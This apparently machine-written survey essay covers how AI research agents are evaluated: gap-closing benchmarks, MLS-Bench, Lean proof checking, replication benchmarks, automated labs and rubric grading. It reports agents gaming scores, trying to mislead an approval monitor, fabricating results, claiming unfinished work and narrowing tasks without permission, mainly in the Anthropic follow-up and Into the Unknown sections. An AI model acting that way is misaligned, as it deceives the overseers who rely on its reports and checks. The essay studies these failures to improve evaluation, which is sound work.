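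Three to five public benchmarks measured each problem. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The baseline is the model before the new training. The formula resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score rather than what a well-trained model can achieve, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

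Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions of the gap closed and takes the corresponding root. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third. The ordinary average is about 57 percent, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40 percent. If the method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, the total is zero. An agent therefore can't get a good score by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. In a separate test, agents that optimized only one benchmark found nothing that generalized, which is fairly direct evidence that a broader score was worth using.

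The evaluation also closed some of the loopholes from April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they had no individual answers to switch back and forth. They never had access to the test questions. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change after the results came in. An AI monitor compared this paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

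In its summary of the follow-up, Anthropic reports that the agents ended up closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually did better than the original model in Petri, a tool in which one AI system converses with another and tries to provoke bad behavior. No one had used the Petri results to choose among these methods, so those results are better evidence than the benchmark scores.

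Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favors methods that scored well by luck. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much agents gain from repeated attempts.

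Unlike in the April study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. The range of ideas also had no clear relationship with the score, possibly because every run now began with AI agents surveying the literature, so even the undirected agents had a broad set of options. The agents were also running on a newer model. They still tended to converge, and 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

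A second AI monitor read the agents' transcripts afterwards and found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some transcripts fall into more than one group). Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its problem. The second monitor may have missed some attempts, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning. Anthropic adds that this may not be true of later models.

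### What the ten scores missed

The weakest part of the evaluation was the check that a method had not made the model worse at other things. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected a method if a score fell clearly below the original. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model's abilities are unchanged. It could also have missed declines in abilities outside the three tests.

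Anthropic more broadly questions whether it is measuring the right things. The ten problems are narrower than those in deployed products. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and without one the agents have no score to improve. Benchmarks and simulated conversations are also only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

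Another experiment shows how easily an independent test can become the agent's target. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was optimizing the Petri score, which had served as an independent check in the main study. The improvement in the score is impressive, but it can no longer serve as outside evidence that the model behaves well.

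### Improving on published papers

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) takes its goals from published research. The system, developed at Google, starts from a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and tries to beat its results. It lists the limitations of the published method, generates ideas for overcoming them and tests the most novel ones on a small part of the data. Ideas that beat the original method in this test are then tried on the full set of datasets and measures. The system then runs ablations, writes a paper and revises it in response to an AI reviewer. A project took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

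ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems. Counting only those 86, the average improvement was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains pulled the average up.

A percentage improvement also means different things on different problems. One of the system's forecasting methods lowered the average squared error over seven datasets from 0.1940 to 0.1892, about 2.5 percent. In another project, on making a language model forget particular information, the overall score rose from 0.705 to 0.916, or 30 percent. A reader who saw only the 30 percent would not know that another measure in the same table, labelled EM, got worse, rising from 0.004 to 0.071 when lower is better.

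ScientistTwo's AI reviewer is a small example of a score that can rise without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. The system revised its papers until ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, gave them a high enough score. For 49 problems, Nam and colleagues also had the papers graded by a separate AI reviewer that the system never used. The first round of revision raised both scores. The second raised ScholarPeer's average from 6.9 to 7.6 out of 10, while the other reviewer's average fell from 5.8 to 5.7. That drop is too small to mean much, but the second round clearly produced no gain in the independent reviewer's scores.

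Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with the human-written originals and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of experiments but rated the human authors' methods slightly sounder. This is better evidence than either AI reviewer provides, but it concerns only the quality of the papers. The original authors had already found a problem worth solving, worked out how to measure progress on it and published a result to beat. Nam and colleagues say their system's improvements do not yet consistently reach the level of the papers that conferences highlight, and they hope to move beyond what they call local refinements.

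### Making a gain mean something

In machine learning, an agent can raise its score by finding a better method, but also by using a larger model, training for longer or tuning the settings more carefully. The score alone does not show which of these the agent did. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the other three in *MLS-Bench*, so that only a better method could raise the score.

The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may edit only the part of the code that the question is about, such as the formula that a model minimizes during training. It cannot edit the evaluation code, and settings that all methods share, such as the length of training, must stay within fixed ranges. If the agent can alter the model itself, a program rejects any model with too many parameters. Each method also has to work under at least three conditions, such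 as different datasets or model sizes, and a geometric mean combines the results.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of the size limit by removing it. Agents did not score higher on average, but some submitted larger models that beat the best human method, and those results would have looked like discoveries. When agents were allowed to edit more of the code, they often made changes unrelated to the question, and performance fell.

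Another experiment used OpenEvolve, which performs the same kind of evolutionary search as AlphaEvolve. The search received scores from two of a task's three settings, and the third was hidden. Scores on the visible settings held steady or improved, but performance on the hidden one got worse. Using two settings was not enough to keep the search from fitting the score instead of improving the method.

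On the benchmark's 100-point scale, matching the best human method on a single measure is worth 50 points. The human methods averaged 42.6 over all the tasks, because different methods are best on different measures. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 after three attempts per task, up from 28.1 after the first. Lyu and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that agents were far from reliably surpassing human methods, but scores have risen quickly since. The documentation for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July, reports scores of 49.9 for Claude Fable 5, 48.3 for Kimi K3 and 42.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 on a 30-task subset. These scores aren't comparable with the human average of 42.6, which covers all 140 tasks, but they make the May conclusion look dated.

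Public tasks also lose some of their value as held-out tests over time. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses AI critics to screen ideas before committing computing time to them, and it trained those critics on some of the subset's tasks. The paper discloses this and keeps those tasks in its evaluation to report on the complete set. Its score on them is therefore weaker evidence of how the critics would handle new problems.

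Restricting what an agent can edit also limits which ideas it can test. Lyu and colleagues made the editable part of each task just wide enough to implement every established strong method. This makes gains easier to interpret, but an idea that requires changes elsewhere, such as to the data and the model together, may not fit. Within these limits, an agent can show that it has a better answer to the question as researchers currently frame it, but not that they should have framed it differently.

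## What can be checked against a proof, a published result or an experiment?

A score can show that one attempt beats another, but the best of a hundred attempts may still be wrong. For some tasks, the rules of logic, a result published by other researchers, or a laboratory measurement can settle whether an answer is right. Software can check an attempt against the rules of logic using almost no resources. Comparing an attempt with a published result takes hours of computing after an expert has prepared the comparison, and a laboratory experiment also uses up materials and equipment time.

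### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and readers miss things. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and software does the checking. Here is one way to state in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = k + k) (hb : ∃ m, b = m + m) :
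    ∃ n, a + b = n + n
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The second assumes that each is some number added to itself, which is what "even" means, and the third is the claim. The proof must supply a suitable n, here k + m, and show that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m). A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions or an earlier step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

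A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found, so an AI model can try thousands of proofs and keep one that passes. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. They note that mathematical systems can verify candidate solutions with negligible effort, often as soon as they generate them, and have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades.

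Formal proof also makes errors less likely to compound over a chain of steps, because Lean can check each intermediate result separately. An agent can then find the step that failed and retry only that one.

### The proofs of late 2026

Between October and December 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems and supplied machine-checked versions of the proofs. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the machine-checked version, written in Lean, followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper, a result the Spanish mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

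VP ≠ VNP, which came in between, concerns two functions of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both functions add up a huge number of products, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains why the sign matters. A computation that uses only addition and multiplication can obtain the determinant in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in n, the number of rows. Since the late 1970s, theorists had conjectured that no such computation can obtain the permanent in polynomially many steps.

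Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant c. Any polynomial n^k can be written as 2^(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n however large k is, so no polynomial is enough. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, with an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out, the best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n steps, so its exact cost is still open.

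Xinzhiyuan's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's paper at 70 pages and its Lean code at 73,000 lines. OpenAI's Lean code is 440,000 lines long. Lean checked both sets of code, which no referee could do line by line in a reasonable time. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, considers this kind of check a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally require.

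### What the proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the intended claim. A human reader has to do that, and Xinzhiyuan lists the questions to answer, such as whether the author left out an assumption or changed a definition. There is much less to read than in the full proof, because only the statement and the definitions behind it matter. This check is more important when one system does all the work. According to Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the same internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

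A formal statement that omits one or two conditions can pose a different problem from the one intended. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no. If a formal version left out "infinite-dimensional" and "complex", a quarter turn of the ordinary plane would be a counterexample, because it moves every line through the center onto a different line. Lean would accept this proof, which would be correct but would answer an elementary question instead of the original one.

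Other mistakes come from definitions that look familiar but behave differently. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A formal statement about the difference between two counts can therefore look like the textbook version but mean something else when the second count is larger.

Some mistakes in formalizing a theorem show up because they make the formal statement impossible to prove. For example, a formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute over every number system would be false, so Lean would accept no proof of it. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, especially when an AI system is searching for anything that Lean will accept.

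Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's large October release of AI-written proofs, cites Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the proof in words. If the formal statement is faithful and only the argument differs, the theorem is still true and the error is in the paper's explanation of why, but if the statement differs, Lean has verified a different theorem.

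Passing a checker also doesn't show that a theorem was worth proving. Lean accepts 3 − 5 = 0 as readily as VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow calls VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year so far in his field, a judgement that rests on knowing what theorists had tried and what they hoped would follow. He also explains that the result does not imply the corresponding statement about ordinary computers, which work with true and false values instead of polynomials, and he thinks the more famous P versus NP question remains far out of reach.

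A proof can be verified without people understanding it. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. A day later, Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years, but could not read the paper without help from AI. Fortnow later got a clearer version from Claude, according to Computational Complexity.

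### Replicating a paper: the weighted tree

Outside mathematics, the closest thing to a known right answer is usually a published result. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and asked them to replicate the experiments. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without seeing the original code. The evaluators then reran each agent's code on a fresh machine, so that an agent could not get credit for a result it had simply typed into a file.

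Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric in the form of a tree, because a single yes-or-no verdict per paper would have been nearly useless when almost every attempt would have failed. The top of the tree is the whole replication, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are single conditions that a submission passes or fails. Each item is weighted by its importance relative to the other items under the same branch. A branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the overall score is calculated the same way.

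Suppose the agent has to replicate a paper about a new battery electrolyte. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Branch (weight) | Condition (weight within the branch) | Grade | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup (1) | The simulated molecules match the paper (1) | Pass | 12.5% |
| Setup (1) | The salt concentration matches the paper (1) | Pass | 12.5% |
| Runs (1) | The standard mixture's simulation finishes (1) | Pass | 12.5% |
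| Runs (1) | The new mixture's simulation finishes (1) | Fail | 12.5% |
| Results (2) | The standard mixture's conductivity matches (1) | Pass | 12.5% |
| Results (2) | The new mixture wins by the published margin (3) | Fail | 37.5% |

The three branches score

- Setup: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1
- Runs: (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 0.5
- Results: (1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.25

and the whole replication scores

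(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.5.

The agent scores 0.5 without reproducing the finding that made the paper worth publishing. If the results had a weight of 8 instead of 2, the same work would score 0.35. The score is calculated mechanically, but from weights that reflect an expert's opinion about what matters in the paper.

The three branches correspond to the three kinds of leaf in PaperBench, which check whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match. Starace and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that grades only the code. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent on this version and 24.4 percent on the full test. Much of the code that looked right evidently did not produce the right results.

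Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so an AI judge did most of the grading, at about $66 per paper. On a set of attempts that people had also graded, the judge scored 0.83 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items. Writing the rubrics was harder to automate, and each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval.

In the main test, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6 percent. These models are now several generations old.

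### Replication in other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) extended the idea to 93 papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Experiments in these fields run in specialized simulators, and a simulation can finish normally and produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical object. For each paper, an expert chose one key claim, reproduced it privately to show that it could be done, and wrote a hidden rubric. Preparing each task took about ten hours of doctoral-level work.

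The final score is the same weighted sum as in PaperBench, except that a leaf can earn partial credit. Wu and colleagues count a paper as fully reproduced only if the score is above 90 percent. They rerun each submission from scratch with the internet disconnected and accept only the files from this rerun as evidence.

The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 59 percent but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. Seventy-one papers were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents tested. On average, the agents earned about 62 percent of the marks for building the model and for running it, but only 43 percent for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. When an agent earned at least 80 percent of the marks for both building and running the model, it fully reproduced the paper only 17 percent of the time.

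*复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, describes GPT-6 Astra's nearly three-hour attempt at a task about a phone with eight small antennas. Both simulations converged, and some measurements, including the isolation between antennas, met the requirements. But one key dimension, which the agent had copied correctly from the paper into its parameter file, never reached the structure that the software simulated, so the agent tested a different antenna from the one in the paper. A checker that looked only at the parameter file, or only at whether the simulation had finished, would have passed the attempt.

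The scores have some weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol graded everything that a simple program could not, including its own submissions and those of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same company. Difficulty also varied between fields, with average scores ranging from 34 percent on radio-frequency filters to 84 percent on computational materials science, so the overall average is a poor guide to how an agent would do in any one field.

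Some benchmarks are less demanding, such as CORE-Bench (2024), which gives the agent a paper's code and data and requires it to reproduce the reported results, according to *TruthInsightBench* (2026) and Starace and colleagues. This is a useful check on whether published code works, but a successful rerun also reproduces any errors in that code.

ReplicatorBench tests how well agents replicate studies in the social and behavioral sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, an agent must first preregister a replication plan, committing to the analysis in writing before carrying it out. This makes it harder to adjust the analysis until the hoped-for result appears. The benchmark then grades how well the agent finds the information it needs, designs and runs the analysis, and interprets the outcome against the original claim. Agents may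 work with new data, which may not show the original finding, and a good replicator should then report the failure. PaperBench and PaperBenchX reward agents for matching published numbers, and an agent that has learned to do so could have the wrong habit for this task.

The Center for Open Science is also building a test of robustness, which is whether a result holds when researchers analyze the same data in another reasonable way. Matching one published number does not show that a result is robust.

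### Turning papers into open problems

A more basic limit of replication as a test of research ability is that a human has already found the answer. In PaperBenchX, the agent can read the reported values in the paper. The paper also shows that the question has an answer, that the method works and roughly what a successful experiment looks like. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that the agent could have thought of the method.

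One way around this is to give agents the paper's problem and hide its solution. *NatureBench* (2026) asks agents to solve the problem independently and match or beat the best published result. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) do this on a much larger scale. Their system, Scientist World, has turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into research environments. *TruthInsightBench* identifies the cost of hand-made answer keys as an obstacle to enlarging such benchmarks. Lu and colleagues avoid that cost by having AI agents build the environments without human review.

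The work passes through four roles:

- A reproducer rebuilds the paper's method and experiment until the main result appears.
- A designer writes the task, sets the measures to improve, and states what must stay fixed.
- A packager makes the whole environment run on any machine.
- A verifier, which took no part in the construction, audits the result.

A new agent can then enter the environment in one of two modes. In "improve" mode it receives the paper's method and tries to make it better. In "innovate" mode it receives the problem, the data and a scoring program, but the folder that held the method is empty.

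If the method leaked into innovate mode, an agent could match the human authors by copying them, and the score would no longer measure invention. Removing the code is not enough to prevent this, because the problem statement may hint at the method, and a scoring program written around the method may accept only answers that resemble it. Lu and colleagues therefore keep the problem description separate from the method description, and a program rejects any environment whose scoring code depends on the method's code. The program also rejects measures of how closely a result agrees with the paper, since those would penalize an agent for doing better than the paper.

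The opposite danger is that the agent makes progress by changing the question. Given a paper on improving Mamba, a type of language-model architecture, an agent might score higher by switching to the more common Transformer. The rules forbid this because it would reveal nothing about how to improve Mamba. The agent also can't see half of the measurements until it has finished.

The score is called Frontier-Normalized Improvement, or FNI:

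FNI = 100 × Σ w × δ / (σ × b)

For each measure, δ is the gain over the paper's method, w is the weight, and σ is the spread of results across a fixed group of leading models. Dividing by σ puts accuracy, speed and error on a common scale. The constant b is set so that the group's average absolute FNI is 100. An FNI of zero means performance equal to the paper's method, and a negative FNI means worse performance.

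Agents beat the paper's method in 84 percent of attempts in improve mode and 74 percent in innovate mode. The innovate figure comes from only ten environments, which Lu and colleagues chose because they need little computing. The agents were also compared with an AI-built reproduction of the human method, often in a smaller experiment than the original. One task, for example, replaces a standard image collection with a 50-category version. A method designed for full-scale training may lose some of its advantage in a smaller experiment, so beating the reproduction is a weaker result than beating the published work.

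An agent that starts with an empty folder may also know a paper's results from its model's training data. The papers date from January 2025 to March 2026, and a model trained after a paper appeared may have been trained on it. Lu and colleagues plan to keep adding new papers, but this helps only if agents attempt them before new models are trained on them.

The selection of papers limits what the environments can test. Lu and colleagues kept papers that propose a method and report a measurable gain, and excluded theory, new datasets and papers whose contribution is a finding. Research with no known result and no way to measure a gain needs another kind of grading, usually a rubric.

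### Why laboratory feedback is slow, costly and noisy

A physical experiment can check a claim that no one has published or proved, but it is much harder to build into an agent's loop. Zitnik and colleagues explain that in biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so the agent has to learn from results that are few, late and noisy.

Noise alone can multiply the cost. Suppose that repeated readings of an electrolyte's conductivity vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that a new mixture really is 0.5 units better than the old one (the numbers are invented). If the laboratory measures each mixture n times, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). To make the improvement twice as large as this error, the laboratory needs

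√(2/n) = 0.25, so n = 32.

Comparing two liquids would take 64 readings, or 32 hours at half an hour each, and the answer could still be wrong. Lean, by contrast, returns the same result every time it checks a given proof.

One response is to automate the laboratory and run many tests. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-5 proposed recipes, the machines tested them, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost per unit of protein was about 40 percent below the previous best.

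This is hill-climbing scored by a real measurement. Each recipe is a hypothesis about what will work, and the laboratory tested it directly, so the result does not depend on a simulation being right. However, the study shows the saving only under its own conditions.

A second project, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), gave AI models far fewer attempts. It connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore and ran 4,079 real experiments. The researchers chose simple solution chemistry because it is cheap, quick and easy to repeat. In one task, a model had to find the proportions of several liquids that produced a target color, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs succeeded.

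DeepTech reports that the models did much better in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on simulated optimization and 16.46 on the real equipment, so a laboratory that used the simulated score to decide whether an agent was ready would have been badly misled.

AISLE also tested how the models handle an equipment fault they haven't been told about. In some runs, the liquid dispenser began to deliver slightly incorrect amounts. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect. Gemini, the best model at finding recipes under normal conditions, failed in all three of its runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the final round. Kimi found the same kind of inconsistency and dismissed it as noise.

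A bad result can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the equipment has drifted or that the reading was off by chance, and one measurement is not enough to tell which. People can find out by repeating old tests and running controls, but every repeat leaves less of the budget for new ideas.

In both projects, people set the goals and the models chose which recipe to try next. The Ginkgo team fixed the conditions and the measure of cost, and the AISLE team chose the chemistry, the targets and the number of rounds. Zitnik and colleagues envision a similar division of work in biomedical research, where AI would continually check hypotheses against new results and record which hypothesis led to each experiment, while scientists would choose which experiments to pursue.

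## How can research with no known answer be graded?

A scientist who gives a student a new research question can't write down the answer in advance or list every possible good paper, but she can usually say what any good paper would have to do. If the question is why one battery electrolyte outlasts another, the paper has to test both under the same conditions, repeat the measurements and rule out at least one rival explanation. A rubric built from such requirements is better at ruling out failures than at certifying successes, because a paper can meet them all and still be dull or wrong.

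### Fifteen unpublished directions

Kim and colleagues used this approach in *Into the Unknown*, where scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and agents attempted them. The 15 follow-ups cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. The agents had substantial computing power and no time limit, and could retry up to five times.

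Each submission faces two rubrics. The integrity rubric covers whether the paper is a truthful account of the work, for example whether the reported numbers match the logs and whether the agent kept held-out data out of development. The other rubric is specific to the direction and covers the required files, the method, the analysis and the scientific targets. To count as valid, a submission must be:

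- honest, which means passing every item on the integrity rubric
- complete, which means supplying every required deliverable
- sufficient, which means reaching every success condition the scientist set

None of the 135 submissions met every success condition. None was valid, and 114 failed on honesty. Only one was complete, and it was also honest.

| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Honest papers (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of success conditions (of 15) |
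|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The integrity failures fall into seven overlapping kinds. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Agents also used held-out data during development (23 submissions), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), and misreported the baseline they were trying to beat (15). In two submissions, the agent presented numbers typed into the code as computed results.

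Claiming to have completed unfinished work and reporting numbers that contradict the record are both fabrication. A mismatch between paper and code can be accidental, since an agent may change a setting without updating the text. A single failed item puts a paper among the 114, so the total does not show how much of each paper was false.

Every submission also failed the rubric for its direction. The most common reason, in 128 submissions, was missing files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. Agents departed from the required method or protocol in 120 submissions, gave an inadequate analysis in 104 and missed the scientific targets in 83.

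### How the agents fell short

Kim and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found three recurring behaviors. One, which appeared in 58 of the submissions, was that the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether everything had run, but based it on the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent never noticed because later reviews relied on the same program.

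In 34 submissions, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the objective. Human researchers do this too, often for good reasons, but they would normally tell whoever set the task.

Kim and colleagues compared each agent's long runs with its short ones and found no meaningful link between running time and the share of items passed on either rubric. This fits the behavior in the logs, since an agent that mistakes unfinished work for finished work will stop without using the remaining time.

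### Strict and average grading

GPT-6 Astra passed 98 percent of integrity items and 84 percent of direction items, yet produced no valid paper. Multiplication accounts for much of the difference, as it did for projects with many steps. Suppose that a paper faces 30 conditions and that an agent meets each one independently (the number 30 is invented). At 98 percent per condition, the chance of meeting all of them is

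0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

and at 84 percent it is

0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.005.

An agent that looks fairly good on average would therefore produce about one passing paper in 200. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 were honest, which is more than this calculation suggests. The integrity rubrics could have fewer than 30 items, or the failures could cluster in a few papers.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that improved from 84 to 90 percent per condition would still pass only about 4 percent of papers. At 95 percent it would pass 21 percent, and at 98 percent more than half. As agents steadily improve, a strict score can stay near zero and then rise quickly, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how far agents are from success. The average score is also flawed, because it gives a fabricated result and a missing log file similar weight.

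Kim and colleagues also report a middle standard, which requires 90 percent of the items. By that standard, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers were honest, eight were complete and four reached the scientist's bar. Six of the nine agents still had no honest papers, so the strict rule was not the reason they scored zero.

### Whether every condition is a fair bar

The strict rule seems right for honesty, because a reader who learns that one experiment in a paper never took place has good reason to doubt the others. The rule is harder to defend for completeness, since a missing plan file makes a paper harder to audit, but the finding may still be correct.

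The success conditions raise a different difficulty, because nobody has done the research and some targets may be out of reach. In one research direction, the agent must find a better way to describe the surroundings of each atom in a simulation of the metal tantalum. The highest rating for data efficiency requires matching an older method's accuracy on the more complex groups of examples with at most half the training data. The highest rating for generality requires a similar gain on three other metals. An item passes only if it gets the highest rating, so a modest gain on either of these counts as a failure.

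GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a task with similar requirements. Its method beat the older one in one test but lost when fitted to all the data, missed the efficiency target and did worse on all three other metals. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper that acknowledged these shortfalls. Kim and colleagues object to its decision to stop, not to the negative finding. But a human researcher might also have stopped and published that finding, and nobody knows whether a better method exists. Failing the success conditions shows that the agent did not achieve what the scientist wanted, but it is weaker evidence of whether the agent did competent research.

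Claude Opus 5 drafted the conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the specifications and rubrics, about seven or eight per direction. Correcting a draft takes much less time than writing one, but a scientist may leave in a condition she would never have written herself or overlook an important omission.

### Conditions written by the people who did the work

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using finished projects. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, chosen from 182 proposals. The original projects took an average of about 270 days. The agent receives a short brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project, with no method or reference paper. It has up to ten hours to return numerical results and a manuscript.

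Each physicist wrote the rubric for their own task. You et al. rejected tasks that appeared purely AI-generated, and a second physicist checked that the rubric reflected insight that only someone who had done the research would have. Because the task's author knows the answer, a program can also check the numbers.

The rubric has two kinds of item. Blockers are requirements essential to scientific validity, and failing one gives the whole attempt a score of zero, as does a wrong number. The other items measure quality. Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points (s) and has a weight (w) from 1 to 10, and an attempt that passes the numerical check and every blocker scores

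100 × Σ(w × s) / (2 × Σw).

Suppose each item is graded out of 2 points. If an item with a weight of 6 gets 2 points and another with a weight of 4 gets 1, the score is 100 × (12 + 4) / 20 = 80. This method is a sensible compromise between strict and average grading, since a good literature review can't make up for a wrong result, but a paper with a correct result can still score well despite a dull introduction. That depends on the author choosing the right blockers.

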